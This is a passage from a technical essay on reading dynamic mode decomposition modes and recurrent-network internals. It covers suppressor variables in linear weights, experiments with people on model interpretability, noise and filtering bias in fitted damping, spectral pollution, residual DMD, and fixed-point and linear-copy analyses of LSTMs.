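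For example, DMD found that the strip has a mode at 70.05 Hz with a damping ratio of 0.0042. A motor that turns at 4,200 revolutions per minute can shake the strip 70 times a second, almost exactly in time with this mode. The engineer can use a textbook formula, 1 divided by twice the damping ratio, to predict that the mode will swing about 119 times as far as it would under a steady push of the same strength. The engineer would then know to change the motor's speed or stiffen the strip. No comparable formula exists for the weights of an LSTM.

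Familiar quantities can also remain available after some engineering of the inputs. In the earlier example, the frequency and decay could still be read from the model when a past measurement replaced the failed sensor. The hospital model had no such quantities, because no short summary of its weights matched a quantity that doctors already knew.

The reply works best when the model has few modes and a linear step turns them back into measurements. It also assumes that the modes belong to the structure and are not products of the method. Lipton himself says that linear models seem to have a better record in studying the natural world, but he knows of no theoretical reason why they must.

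### How linear weights mislead

Even a linear model with two inputs can mislead people. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares models using Lipton's three senses, states that the size and sign of a linear model's weights "directly indicate contribution". *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a simple counterexample.

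Suppose that sensor 1 on a wing records a vibration s plus engine noise d, while sensor 2 records the noise alone:

x₁ = s + d,  x₂ = d

The best estimate of the vibration is x₁ − x₂, so readings of 5 and 2 give a vibration of 3. Sensor 2 doesn't detect the vibration at all, and the model uses it only to subtract the noise. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Because the weights are 1 and −1, a reader could wrongly conclude that the two sensors are equally informative about the vibration.

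A suppressor can even get a larger weight than the channel that carries the signal. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, a model uses two channels with correlated noise to distinguish two conditions. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and the second only 0.04. The best linear combination reaches 0.92 and gives the second channel twice the weight of the first.

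Haufe and colleagues explain the problem by distinguishing filters from patterns. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from the sensors, and a pattern is how that signal appears at each sensor. In the wing example, the filter for the vibration is (1, −1) and its pattern is (1, 0). People who want to know where a signal is present need the pattern, but a model trained to estimate the signal gives them the filter.

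For a single signal, the pattern is proportional to the covariance matrix of the sensors times the filter. If the vibration and the noise are independent and each has a variance of 1, the calculation is

[[2, 1], [1, 1]] × (1, −1) = (1, 0)

which correctly gives sensor 2 a value of zero.

### Are DMD modes filters or patterns?

Modes are patterns, so they avoid this problem. DMD forecasts each snapshot by adding up modes, and the entries of a mode show how strongly its oscillation appears at each sensor. The matrix that DMD fits still has the problem.

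Suppose that the vibration shrinks by 10% at each step, the engine noise halves, and neither affects the other. For the same two sensors, DMD then finds

A = [[0.9, −0.4], [0, 0.5]]

The −0.4 entry only corrects for the noise in sensor 1 fading faster than the vibration. It can look as if a high reading at sensor 2 pushes down the next reading at sensor 1, but there is no such influence. The modes correctly show where each signal appears. The vibration appears only at sensor 1, so the mode for the eigenvalue 0.9 is (1, 0). The noise appears equally at both sensors, so the mode for 0.5 is (1, 1).

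*Personalized identification, prediction, and stimulation of neural oscillations via data-driven models* (2023), which applies DMD to epilepsy, writes the matrix A as a product of the modes, the eigenvalues and the inverse of the table of modes. The rows of that inverse are filters, and in the wing example the row that extracts the vibration is (1, −1), the same misleading pair as before. To see where an oscillation appears, an engineer should therefore look at the modes, not at the rows of the inverse or individual entries of A.

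The problem can also return when somebody trains another model on the modes. Fukuma and colleagues trained a linear classifier on their merged modes, and the weights of such a classifier are again filters. Haufe and colleagues caution that a pattern is only as correct as the decomposition it comes from.

Later work extended the criticism to methods that explain other models. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) states that such examples refute the idea that linear models are easy to interpret. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that converting weights into patterns gives the suppressor no importance, but a common test that shuffles one input at a time gives it some. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the two-sensor example to make the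 same point about common explanation methods.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, add that a model with only a few nonzero weights isn't safe from misinterpretation either, because any of them may belong to a suppressor. For example, suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure changes with age, a good model may still need age as an input. They conclude that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing how the data arose, though they accept that simplicity can make some interpretations easier. Nonlinear models have the same problem, so none of this makes an LSTM easier to interpret.

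### Experiments with people

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest experiments on whether people benefit from readable models. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features of the apartment or eight. On ordinary apartments, all the groups received the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the model was presented.

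In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict before they saw its answer. Those who could see the weights of the two-feature model guessed best, and those who could see all eight weights of the eight-feature model guessed worse than those who saw no weights. Visible weights therefore made the model easier to simulate only when there were few of them. Participants who saw two weights also followed the model's advice no more closely than those who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions, although on average they all would have done better by accepting its advice.

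The researchers also tested whether people could catch a mistake by the model. They invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high.

| Experiment | Participants | Design | Effect of visible weights on correcting the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected it less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | People corrected it less |
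| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants saw a warning about unusual apartments | People corrected it less without the warning; no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights overloaded people with information, causing them to overlook the unusual number of bathrooms. The fourth experiment fits this explanation, since a one-line warning removed the disadvantage.

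But the weights helped the researchers see that the model put an unreasonably high value on extra bathrooms, and they used this to design an apartment that it would misprice. They write that a black-box model would have made such an analysis harder. They were like engineers who look for weaknesses in a model before its approval, while the participants were more like operators who use the model case by case. The experiments give reason to doubt that visible parts help operators, but they didn't test whether engineers with time to study a model would find more of its faults if they could see its parts.

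The number of parts may also matter less for some tasks than for others. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) asked people to pick the more accurate of two models using explanations. The number of features in the explanation had no detectable effect, though linear explanations, the simplest kind, worked best.

Among the newer studies, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the subject of DMD because it concerns time series. The researchers showed 200 people artificial curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, with highlighting to mark the part of each curve that had decided its class. They deliberately made the highlighting less accurate for some groups. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants had to predict the class of 20 more. Their predictions were worse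 when the highlighting overlapped the true region by only 70% or 55%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

Even with perfectly correct highlighting, only some participants did well above chance, so a correct explanation does not guarantee understanding. Some who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. A person can therefore pass a simulation test without grasping the rule.

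Other recent results are more encouraging. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), people who had plots explaining a model correctly answered about 48% of the questions on how it worked, compared with 20% by guessing. They identified its weaknesses about 33% of the time, compared with 17% by guessing. When they corrected the model's predictions, the average error was 99, compared with 121 for the model alone. All the participants had the plots, so the experiment does not show how much the plots contributed. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), 25 people correctly answered 83% of the warm-up questions using plots of a model that adds up the effects of its inputs within separate regions of the data.

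*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested neural networks that first predict named concepts and then use them to reach an answer. Laypeople changed the concepts to see how this affected the answer, and their recall of the concepts eventually improved. But they had to probe the model themselves, which may not be practical for every user. In another part of the work, participants reported giving the model's predictions little weight and preferring their own intuition.

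No published experiment appears to have tested people on DMD modes. The results for apartment prices may not carry over, because the participants were laypeople new to the model, whereas a vibration engineer has years of practice with frequencies and damping. But eight weights were too many for those participants, and Dias and colleagues kept 140 patterns for their model of the Strait of Gibraltar. A direct test could give engineers the same forecasts with either a set of modes or an explained LSTM, then measure how well they predict the response to a new disturbance and how often they find a planted fault.

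## Do the parts that the method finds belong to the real system?

An engineer can read a frequency or a damping ratio correctly from a DMD model and still be wrong about the aircraft. If the fit keeps ten patterns, DMD returns ten eigenvalues, even when the data are random numbers. Noisy sensors, filtered data, or a list of functions that does not capture how the system moves can each produce false modes.

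### How noise adds false damping

Suppose a quantity follows the rule x → ax with a = 0.99, so that it loses 1% at each step. A sensor records x̃ₜ = xₜ + nₜ, where nₜ is random noise that averages to zero. For a single quantity, the multiplier with the smallest total squared error is

â = (sum of x̃ₜ₊₁x̃ₜ) / (sum of x̃ₜ²)

Now divide the top and the bottom by the number of steps. In the top, the noise averages out, because the noise at one step is unrelated both to the signal and to the noise at the next step. What remains is a times the average of xₜ², which is the signal power P. In the bottom, each noise value multiplies itself. Squares are never negative, so they cannot cancel, and they add the noise variance σ² to the signal power. With enough data, the estimate therefore approaches

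â = aP / (P + σ²)

With P = 1 and σ² = 0.1, this gives 0.99/1.1 = 0.90. The quantity takes 69 steps to halve, but the model predicts 6.6.

More data does not help, because the number of snapshots does not appear in the formula. Dawson, Hemati and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing and correcting for the effect of sensor noise*, derived a matrix version of the formula that holds when the noise is weak. In their simulations, the error of ordinary DMD stopped falling after a certain number of snapshots. They attribute this to least squares, which allows for errors in the later snapshot of each pair but treats the earlier one as exact.

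Noise affects the frequencies much less. If it shrinks every entry of the matrix by the same factor, the eigenvalues get smaller but keep their angles, which determine the frequencies. Dawson and colleagues conclude that sensor noise has comparatively little effect for someone who only needs the modes and their frequencies.

Damping matters for safety in flutter, a vibration in which airflow feeds energy into a wing faster than the structure can absorb it. As an aircraft speeds up, the damping can fall to zero, and beyond that speed the vibration grows and can destroy the wing. Suppose the true multiplier just past this point is 1.01. With the same noise as before, least squares gives 1.01/1.1, or about 0.92, so the engineer sees a growing vibration as one that dies out quickly. This problem is known in the field, and *Enhanced Subspace Dynamic Mode Decomposition for Operational Modal Analysis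 of Aerospace Structures* (2025) proposes a new variant of DMD because DMD has low accuracy on noisy vibration data.

At high sampling rates, even very little noise can make DMD overestimate how fast a vibration decays. In the steel-strip experiment described earlier, with 8,192 snapshots a second, DMD gave a halving time of 0.92 seconds for the first vibration. By the formula above, noise with one ten-thousandth of the signal's power would cut that estimate to 0.44 seconds. The experiment used hundreds of time delays, which should have made the effect smaller. Dawson and colleagues saw the bias shrink as they lengthened their snapshots with delayed copies, keeping only the two strongest patterns.

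### Removing the bias

Total least squares allows for errors in both snapshots of each pair and finds the smallest corrections that make all the pairs fit one linear rule. In the example, it recovers 0.99 if there is enough data and the noise is equally strong in both snapshots.

Forward-backward DMD runs the fit in both directions. In the forward fit, noise shrinks the multiplier from its true value of 0.99 to 0.90. The backward fit predicts each snapshot from the one after it, so its multiplier should be 1/0.99, or 1.010, but noise shrinks this too, to about 0.917. Inverting 0.917 gives a forward multiplier of 1.091, which is too large by about as much as 0.90 is too small. The square root of 0.90 × 1.091 is 0.991, almost the true value.

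Dawson and colleagues tested both methods on an artificial pattern in which a growing wave soon hides a fading one. Over 1,000 samples of noise, ordinary DMD gave the fading wave almost double its true decay rate on average. Forward-backward DMD reduced the error in the average eigenvalue by 88%. They also analysed 500 snapshots of the flow behind a cylinder in a water channel. This flow repeats regularly, so its modes should neither grow nor fade. Ordinary DMD wrongly showed the weaker, faster modes fading, while total least squares gave eigenvalues with very little decay.

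Both corrections also remove the influence of disturbances that act on the system itself, such as a gust that changes how a wing moves. Whether that is desirable depends on the model's purpose. A third correction subtracts the noise variance directly and keeps the influence of real disturbances, but it requires an accurate figure for the sensor noise.

Optimised DMD fits the sum of modes to the whole recording at once, rather than to pairs of neighbouring snapshots. It has to search for the best fit step by step, and may stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Askham and Kutz (2017), in *Variable projection methods for an optimized dynamic mode decomposition*, repeated the test with the two waves. Optimised DMD's eigenvalues for the growing wave were up to ten times as accurate as those from the other methods, but it reproduced the snapshots only marginally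 better. A model can therefore match its data closely and still have the wrong eigenvalues.

None of these methods gives the uncertainty of an eigenvalue. Colbrook's review lists a version of optimised DMD that uses bagging, which repeats the fit on many random selections of the snapshots. If an eigenvalue varies widely between selections, the data do not determine it well. A narrow spread is weaker evidence, because every selection can share the same bias. With ordinary DMD, almost every large selection in the example above would give a value near 0.90, and none would indicate 0.99.

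### Aircraft spin from noisy measurements

An aircraft in a spin falls along a spiral path with its wings stalled. The forces on it depend on its recent motion as well as its present state, which makes a spin hard to model from wind-tunnel tests. In *Learning Aircraft Spin Dynamics from Measurement Data Using Hankel DMDc*, Swaminathan and Manathara (2025) fitted DMD models with time delays and control inputs to simulated spins of two aircraft, the F-18 fighter and the T-2, a small-scale model of a transport aircraft. They added realistic noise to the simulated measurements and left real flight data for future work.

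Gyroscopes, wind vanes and accelerometers have different noise levels, which violates the assumption behind total least squares. Swaminathan and Manathara subtracted each sensor's known noise variance from the averages in the least-squares formula. In the one-quantity example, this means dividing 0.99 by 1.1 − 0.1, which gives the correct 0.99.

The first test used a small artificial system that settles into a steady cycle. When the sensors had unequal noise, the standard fit predicted unstable oscillations, whereas the corrected model followed the cycle. Noise therefore does not always add damping to the fitted model. It does in the simple formula, which covers one quantity without delays or inputs, but it can have the opposite effect in larger models. The correction depends on accurate estimates of sensor noise. The fit held up when the assumed noise levels of the output sensors were wrong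 by 5%, but became notably worse at 10%.

The aircraft models needed data from many past time steps to predict accurately. Without these delays, the typical error of the T-2 model on later data was 25% of the signal's range. With 149 delays, it was 4.5% for the sideslip angle. The model also worked for control movements unlike those in its training data. In a different steady spin, its error for the angle of attack rose from 4.8% to 6.5%. On a scale where 100% is a perfect match and 0% is no better than always predicting the average, most predictions scored close to 90%, and the worst scored 38%.

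These scores may somewhat overstate how well the method predicts. Swaminathan and Manathara chose the number of delays and patterns by trial and error, and for the small system they did this by comparing predictions with the test data. They also ran only the corrected method on the aircraft, so the comparison with standard DMD comes from the small system. More importantly for interpretability, they judged the aircraft models by their predictions and did not compare the eigenvalues with known values. The results are good evidence that the models can predict a spin, but much weaker evidence that any one of their 24 or 30 modes is a property of the aircraft.

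### How filtering hides damping

Researchers often filter a recording before they analyse it. A low-pass filter removes fast changes, which makes each value easy to predict from the few before it. A linear model can then fit the filtered recording well as a sum of oscillations that barely fade, however strongly the original system is damped.

In *Linearizing and Forecasting*, Di Antonio, Gili and colleagues (2026) showed this with a simulated random process of ten variables whose eigenvalues they knew. DMD with time delays recovered the eigenvalues from a long unfiltered recording. After low-pass filtering, the method gave modes with almost no damping, and discarding the noisier patterns before the fit did not solve the problem.

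A recurrent network did better on the same filtered data. It had 2,000 linear units with fixed connections between them. Training adjusted only the weights that turn the units' activity into a prediction. When the predictions are fed back as inputs, the whole network follows a single linear rule, so its eigenvalues can be computed. Di Antonio and colleagues also added random noise to the units. With the right amount of noise, the network's eigenvalues closely matched the true ones, even when the recording had only 350 snapshots.

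The contrast between readable DMD and unreadable recurrent networks does not hold here, because this recurrent network is linear and so has the same kind of modes as a DMD model. In this test, its modes were closer to the true ones than the DMD model's were.

Adding more noise pushes the eigenvalues towards stronger damping. Di Antonio and colleagues chose a noise level at which the network remained stable, predicted later data well and reproduced the correlations between variables. For the simulated process, they could then check the eigenvalues against the true values.

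This check was not possible in the main application, brain scans of 20 healthy people at rest, because nobody knows the true eigenvalues of a resting brain. The networks predicted the last 37.5 seconds of the recordings well, using about 60 important modes per person, but the scans cannot confirm the damping of these modes. The strongest mode in one example had a frequency of about 0.02 Hz, within the range of 0.01 to 0.1 Hz to which standard processing had limited the signals. The method also assumes that brain activity fluctuates around a single resting point, which may not hold when people are doing a task.

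### Eigenvalues that belong to no real behaviour

DMD can also find false modes in perfect data. If a wheel turns by 60 degrees at each step and a sensor records only the horizontal position of a point on its rim, the readings are 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1 again. Over a full cycle, the products of neighbouring readings add up to 1.5 and the squares add up to 3, so DMD finds a multiplier of 1.5/3 = 0.5. In this model the reading halves at every step, but the real wheel never slows down, and every true eigenvalue of its motion has size 1.

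The false eigenvalue arises because the next reading also depends on the vertical position, which the model leaves out. Least squares keeps only the part of the next reading that the present one can predict, and the loss of the rest looks like decay. Adding the previous reading to the model fixes this, as it did for the failed sensor. The rule becomes xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁, whose eigenvalues, 0.5 ± 0.87i, have size 1 and an angle of 60 degrees.

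For most nonlinear systems, no finite list of functions is complete in this way, so the matrix always leaves something out. Mathematicians call the resulting false eigenvalues spectral pollution. Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko (2024) show in *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* that adding functions to the list does not necessarily remove them. When they kept adding functions to extended DMD for an oscillator like the one described earlier, the eigenvalues did not settle down and false ones remained.

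Some systems have a continuous range of frequencies, called a continuous spectrum. A frictionless pendulum takes 18% longer per swing when it swings out to 90 degrees than when it barely moves, and every angle in between has its own period, so its possible swings cover a continuous range of frequencies. Chaotic flows can have a continuous spectrum too, because part of their motion never repeats. A matrix with 50 rows has at most 50 eigenvalues, so it has to replace the range with separate frequencies that have no special role in the real system. *KoopGen* (2026) describes a fixed Koopman matrix as suited to systems with a discrete spectrum, meaning separate frequencies, and discusses models in which the matrix changes with the state. Such a model has no single list of eigenvalues for an engineer to read.

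A recording can also contain both regular oscillations and chaotic motion. Colbrook and colleagues separated the two in a chaotic flow inside a cavity by comparing functions of the flow with their own later values. The resemblance persists at any delay for a regular oscillation but fades for chaotic motion as the delay grows.

The user's settings can also change the set of modes. Askham and Kutz tested ways of choosing the number of patterns on the two-wave data, which have exactly four eigenvalues. A common rule keeps enough patterns to account for 90%, 99% or 99.9% of the energy in the data. The number it kept varied greatly with the noise level and the number of snapshots. A formula by Matan Gavish and David Donoho correctly gave four every time, although the noise in this test was the kind the formula assumes.

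### Residual DMD: an error for each eigenvalue

Residual DMD, which Colbrook and Alex Townsend published in 2023, tests each eigenvalue separately. A true mode comes with a function g of the state that the system multiplies by λ at every step. The test measures how far the data depart from this:

error² = (average of |g(xₜ₊₁) − λg(xₜ)|²) / (average of |g(xₜ)|²)

For the wheel with one reading, the false eigenvalue 0.5 has an error of 0.87, which is large given that g has size 1. With the previous reading included, both eigenvalues have an error of zero. Calculating these errors requires no new measurements and no knowledge of the true eigenvalues.

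The error also limits how long a mode stays valid. If the functions of the state do not grow on average, a one-step error of ε adds up to at most about nε after n steps. A mode with an error of 0.001 is off by no more than about 0.1 after 100 steps. This bounds the average error over states, but a safety proof usually needs a bound for every state in a set.

Colbrook and colleagues applied this kind of test to monthly satellite maps of Arctic sea ice from 1979 to 2021. Extended DMD produced many eigenvalues, but only 17 had small errors. One describes the average ice cover, and 11 describe the yearly cycle and its overtones. The other five describe patterns that fade with an average decay time of 233 months, which means that they halve in about 13 years. The main one is concentrated in the Barents and Kara Seas. An earlier study using DMD without error bounds had not found this decay in the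 Arctic.

The results also passed a check from Koopman theory. If two functions each evolve according to a single eigenvalue, their product evolves according to the product of the two eigenvalues. The fading seasonal patterns should therefore match the slow decay multiplied by the yearly cycle, and the correlations were about 0.98 for the two patterns that Colbrook and colleagues report. Over 132 three-year forecasts, models built from the verified modes also had smaller errors than DMD with delays, particularly for the later months.

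Even so, the slow decay may not belong to the ice itself. The model has no input for rising temperatures, so their steady influence could end up in the eigenvalues, like that of the unrecorded motor in the earlier example. Colbrook and colleagues suggest a link between this mode and the decline of the ice under climate change, but call it "likely nuanced". The record is also only a little over twice as long as the decay time.

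Residual DMD does not correct for sensor noise. In the first example of this section, the false multiplier 0.90 has an error of 0.41 and the true multiplier 0.99 has an error of 0.42. The large errors indicate that something is wrong, but the false multiplier looks slightly better than the true one. Small errors can also be misleading if there are too few snapshots. A model with as many functions as snapshots can usually match every recorded step exactly, which makes the computed errors zero even for random data.

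### What no algorithm can learn

Colbrook and colleagues prove that no algorithm can remove all false modes for every system, even with unlimited, noise-free data. One of their results covers continuous, reversible systems on a disc that preserve area, as an idealised system without friction does, and another covers smooth, reversible systems on a line segment. In both cases, no procedure that simply improves with more data, a larger model or longer simulations will find the correct spectrum of every system in the class. A procedure that uses randomness cannot guarantee success with a probability above 50%. These results apply to neural networks as much as to DMD.

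The proofs construct systems that fit the data an algorithm has used but have a different spectrum from the one the algorithm is approaching. This is possible because averages over time can converge arbitrarily slowly, so nobody can tell in general when there is enough data, and because it can be impossible to tell whether a system is still settling down or has reached its long-term behaviour.

The 50% figure means that, for any algorithm, there is some system in the class on which it cannot be relied on to do better. It does not mean that algorithms fail on half of all systems. Colbrook and colleagues stress that their examples come from widely studied classes, but a particular wing or power plant may be much easier.

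If a system preserves volume and the user knows a bound on how far one step can separate two nearby states, an algorithm exists that converges to the correct spectrum and gives error bounds. If only one of these conditions holds, the user has to take two limits one after the other, for example by first collecting unlimited data for a fixed list of functions and then extending the list. If neither holds, three limits are necessary. Real projects have finite data, so they cannot complete even the first limit. *Convergent Methods for Koopman Operators on Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) proves a related result for the function spaces used in kernel methods, where two limits are not enough even with exact information.

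Exact modes are harder to establish than approximate ones. For a class of smooth, volume-preserving systems, Colbrook and colleagues show that no single-limit algorithm can reliably decide whether a system has any eigenvalue other than 1, and so whether it has any exact oscillation. For the same class, an algorithm can find approximate modes and bound their errors. An engineer can therefore hope to show that a pattern behaves almost like a mode for a stated time, but cannot in general prove from data that it is an exact mode. The same limitation applies to Koopman autoencoders, which search for coordinates in which the motion is exactly linear.

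### Checks before reading a mode as a fact

The first check is to run the fit forwards and backwards. The two results agree if there is no noise and the model leaves nothing out. They were 0.90 and 1.09 in the noise example, and they would be 0.5 and 2 for the wheel with one reading. When the gap is that wide, the damping from either fit alone is unreliable. If noise is the cause, the frequency may still be usable.

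The engineer can then refit the model with a different number of patterns, number of delays and list of functions. The eigenvalue of a real vibration should stay nearly the same, while false eigenvalues tend to move or vanish. The engineer should measure the error of each surviving eigenvalue on snapshots not used in the fit, preferably from a separate test run.

Filtering needs a different check, because every fit to the same filtered recording can be wrong in the same way. The engineer can simulate a system with known eigenvalues close to those found, using the same noise, filter and recording length, and see whether the method recovers the known values. Di Antonio and colleagues did this with their ten-variable process.

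Evidence from outside the data, such as agreement with theory, is especially valuable. The steel strip's bending frequencies agreed with beam theory to within 1.3%, and a tidal mode in the Strait of Gibraltar travelled at about the speed wave theory predicts. Neither comparison tested the damping, which theory often can't predict as simply.

A mode that passes these checks supports a limited claim, such as "at this airspeed and fuel load, the wing vibrates in this pattern at 11 Hz, and the description holds to within 10% for 200 steps". The checks need to be repeated for any other airspeed. Where damping is the safety margin, the engineer also needs a range for the damping and should use the low end. For the first vibration of the steel strip, two methods gave halving times of 0.67 and 0.92 seconds, so the cautious choice is 0.92 seconds, which means weaker damping.

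## How opaque are recurrent networks?

People can find out more about how a recurrent network works than the argument for linear models assumes. A trained RNN is a rule that turns one state into the next, so researchers can study it with the same mathematics they use for a vibrating wing. David Sussillo and Omri Barak published a well-known way of doing this, called fixed-point analysis, in 2013. It finds eigenvalues for a nonlinear network, although each set holds only near one hidden state.

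### Fixed-point analysis

The method has four steps:

1. Hold the input constant, often at zero, so that each hidden state depends only on the one before it: hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, 0).
2. Search for hidden states that this rule barely changes. A computer can start from states that the network visited on real data and adjust each one to make the distance between h and F(h, 0) as small as possible. If the distance reaches zero, the state is a fixed point h*, and the network can rest there until the input changes.
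3. Linearise the rule around h*. For small deviations, hₜ − h* ≈ J(hₜ₋₁ − h*), where J, the Jacobian, is a table of slopes. Its entry in row 5, column 9 gives the effect of a small change in cell 9 on cell 5 one step later.
4. Find the eigenvalues of J. If all of them have a size below 1, the network returns to h* after a small push. A size above 1 means that the network moves away from h* in some direction. An eigenvalue close to 1 means that a push leaves a lasting change, which the network can use as memory.

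A network with a single cell and the rule hₜ = tanh(1.5 hₜ₋₁) has fixed points at 0, 0.859 and −0.859. The rule's slope is 1.5 at 0 and 0.39 at the other two, so a small deviation from 0 grows by 50% at each step, while a small deviation from 0.859 shrinks by 61%. Every positive starting value ends up at 0.859 and every negative one at −0.859, so the cell keeps the sign of its starting value. A DMD model cannot settle at one of two values in this way, because a linear rule has either one fixed point, at zero, or infinitely many.

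In 2019, Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues used fixed-point analysis on networks that judge whether a review is positive or negative. *An Operator Theoretic Approach for Analyzing Sequence Neural Networks* (Naiman and Azencot, 2021) recounts that the hidden states gathered along a line. Positive words moved the state in one direction along it and negative words in the other. The networks were mainly counting positive and negative words, which a person can understand without examining any weights.

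The method works less well when a network never comes close to a fixed point. Naiman and Azencot trained a network with 48 hidden cells to remember three digits while it received 30 blanks and then repeat the digits, which it did without errors. They linearised it around a fixed point for a blank input, and the Jacobian differed by only 11% from the identity matrix. When they replaced the network's later hidden states with predictions from this linearisation, accuracy was zero in most cases. It improved substantially only when the network supplied almost the whole sequence.

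This comparison may understate how well fixed-point analysis works. Naiman and Azencot were testing it against their own method, and they used the slopes at only one fixed point, although a search can find many.

### Fitting a linear model to the hidden states

Naiman and Azencot's own method records the hidden states of the trained network as it runs on data, then applies a variant of DMD to these snapshots. This gives a linear approximation of the network whose eigenvalues and eigenvectors describe all the recorded states, not just those near a fixed point.

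They first tried this on a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, with 256 cells. The network correctly classified about 87% of test reviews from the film site IMDB. For the analysis they used 64 reviews, which they padded to 1,000 words each. Four eigenvalues had a size above 0.99:

| Eigenvalue | Words until that part of the state halves |
|---|---|
| 0.9999 | about 6,900 |
| 0.9965 | about 200 |
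| 0.9942 ± 0.0035i (a pair) | about 120 |

Only four parts of the network's state can carry information through a long review, because every other part decays by half in fewer than 70 words. The two with real eigenvalues were associated with positive words such as "amazing", and the complex pair with negative words such as "mess". A weaker part of the state responded to phrases such as "not bad".

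To check this on the whole test set, Naiman and Azencot used an automatic classification of words as positive or negative. On average, 62% of the positive words and 74% of the negative ones scored highly on the matching eigenvector. For an LSTM, the figures were 76% and 83%. They do not report how many neutral words also scored highly. Since these parts of the state fade slowly, a neutral word straight after "amazing" could easily score highly too.

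In the other experiment, Naiman and Azencot trained an LSTM with 64 cells to compress and reproduce recordings of normal heartbeats. They classified a beat as abnormal if the network reproduced it badly, and this was correct for 98.6% of the test beats. When they kept only one pair of eigenvectors at a time and decoded the result, each of four pairs matched a different feature of a normal beat. For example, one pair matched the dip at the third of the 140 measurements, and another the peak at the 103rd. Principal component analysis, which finds the strongest patterns but ignores their order in time, matched all four features less closely.

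They also concluded that the LSTM represents every heartbeat much like a normal one, which would explain why it reproduces abnormal beats badly. Their evidence is that normal and abnormal beats overlapped when only the five strongest eigenvectors were kept. But the complete hidden states separated the two groups better, so some of the overlap may come from discarding the rest of the state.

### How faithful is the linear copy?

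The copy gave the same classification as the network for over 99% of the reviews and over 97% of the heartbeats. This agreement was easier to achieve because the copy only had to predict one step ahead, starting each time from the network's own hidden state. One more word rarely changes the classification of a long review, so even a copy that left the state unchanged might have done well.

The copy matched the network's hidden states less closely than its classifications. For the reviews, the squared error averaged 0.095 of the state's squared size, so a typical prediction was off by about 31% of the state's size. For the heartbeats, it was off by 7%. Naiman and Azencot also followed the phrase "not bad and very good" word by word. After "and", the network's state was at −0.440 on its main axis and the copy's was at 0.003, but both ended on the positive side.

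The one-cell network shows that agreement at each step can be misleading. Starting from 0.1, the cell takes ten steps to reach 0.853. DMD fitted to these values gives a multiplier of 1.10. By Naiman and Azencot's measure, this copy has an error of only 0.029, less than a third of the figure for the reviews. If the network's answer is the sign of the cell, the copy is always right. But an engineer who read the multiplier would conclude that the state grows by 10% per step without limit. After 50 steps on its own, the copy is at about 12, while the real cell has settled at 0.859.

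Letting the copy run on its own output is therefore more informative. Naiman and Azencot did this for the network that remembers digits. The network supplied the first three hidden states, by which time it had received all the digits, and the copy supplied the other 33. Accuracy was still above 80%. This is good evidence that the copy captured how the network stores the digits, though the task suits the method because the inputs after the digits are almost all blanks.

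The copy's main weakness on the reviews is that it leaves out the input. The next hidden state depends on the next word, but the matrix can only represent the average effect of the words that followed in the data. The unrecorded motor in the earlier DMD example distorted the eigenvalue in the same way.

### A linear copy that includes the inputs

Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2026), in *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization*, avoid this problem by using DMD with control. They record the cell states and hidden states of a trained LSTM and fit a linear rule to each layer:

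sₜ = A sₜ₋₁ + B uₜ

Here sₜ contains both kinds of state. For the first layer, uₜ is the network's input, and for each later layer it is the output of the layer below. Joining the layers gives one large linear model.

Termehchi and colleagues use this model to estimate how much an LSTM's predictions suffer when its inputs differ from the training data. They treat the difference as a disturbance added to the input. Suppose a copy with one state has A = 0.9 and B = 0.2. A constant disturbance of 1 adds 0.2 to the state at every step, and 90% of the accumulated shift carries over to the next step. The total shift approaches 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, which is twice the disturbance. For a full-size copy, engineers can compute the largest such multiple over all frequencies of disturbance, called the H∞ norm. If it is 2 and the square root of the disturbance's summed squares is 0.5, no hidden state of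 the copy moves by more than 1.

They tested the method on an LSTM with two layers of 128 cells, which forecast the next 24 hours of a building's electricity use from the previous 96. The copy had 512 states, but only 50 combinations of them responded appreciably to the input. Over a range of disturbances, the LSTM's error never rose by more than the limit calculated from the copy. A competing method gave looser limits, and none for disturbances above about 0.35 kilowatts.

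Termehchi and colleagues also used the copy to design a correction that they added to the LSTM's input at each step. The correction cut the mean squared error by 75% on data with disturbances of fixed size and by 59% on data with random ones. It would probably not have worked if the copy had borne little resemblance to the LSTM.

However, the limit is proved only for the copy, and the calculation does not account for the gap between the copy and the LSTM. Termehchi and colleagues do not report how large this gap is. They also fitted the copy to hidden states from the test data, so the experiment does not show how well the copy would work on another month's data.

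A large disturbance can change how an LSTM's gates behave, and a linear copy of the network cannot reproduce that change. For example, if an LSTM cell receives 0.1 at every step and its forget gate stays at 0.9, the cell settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. If a disturbance holds the gate at 0.99 instead, the cell settles at 10. A linear copy fitted only to data with the gate near 0.9 would greatly underestimate this increase.

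### When the copy and the network differ

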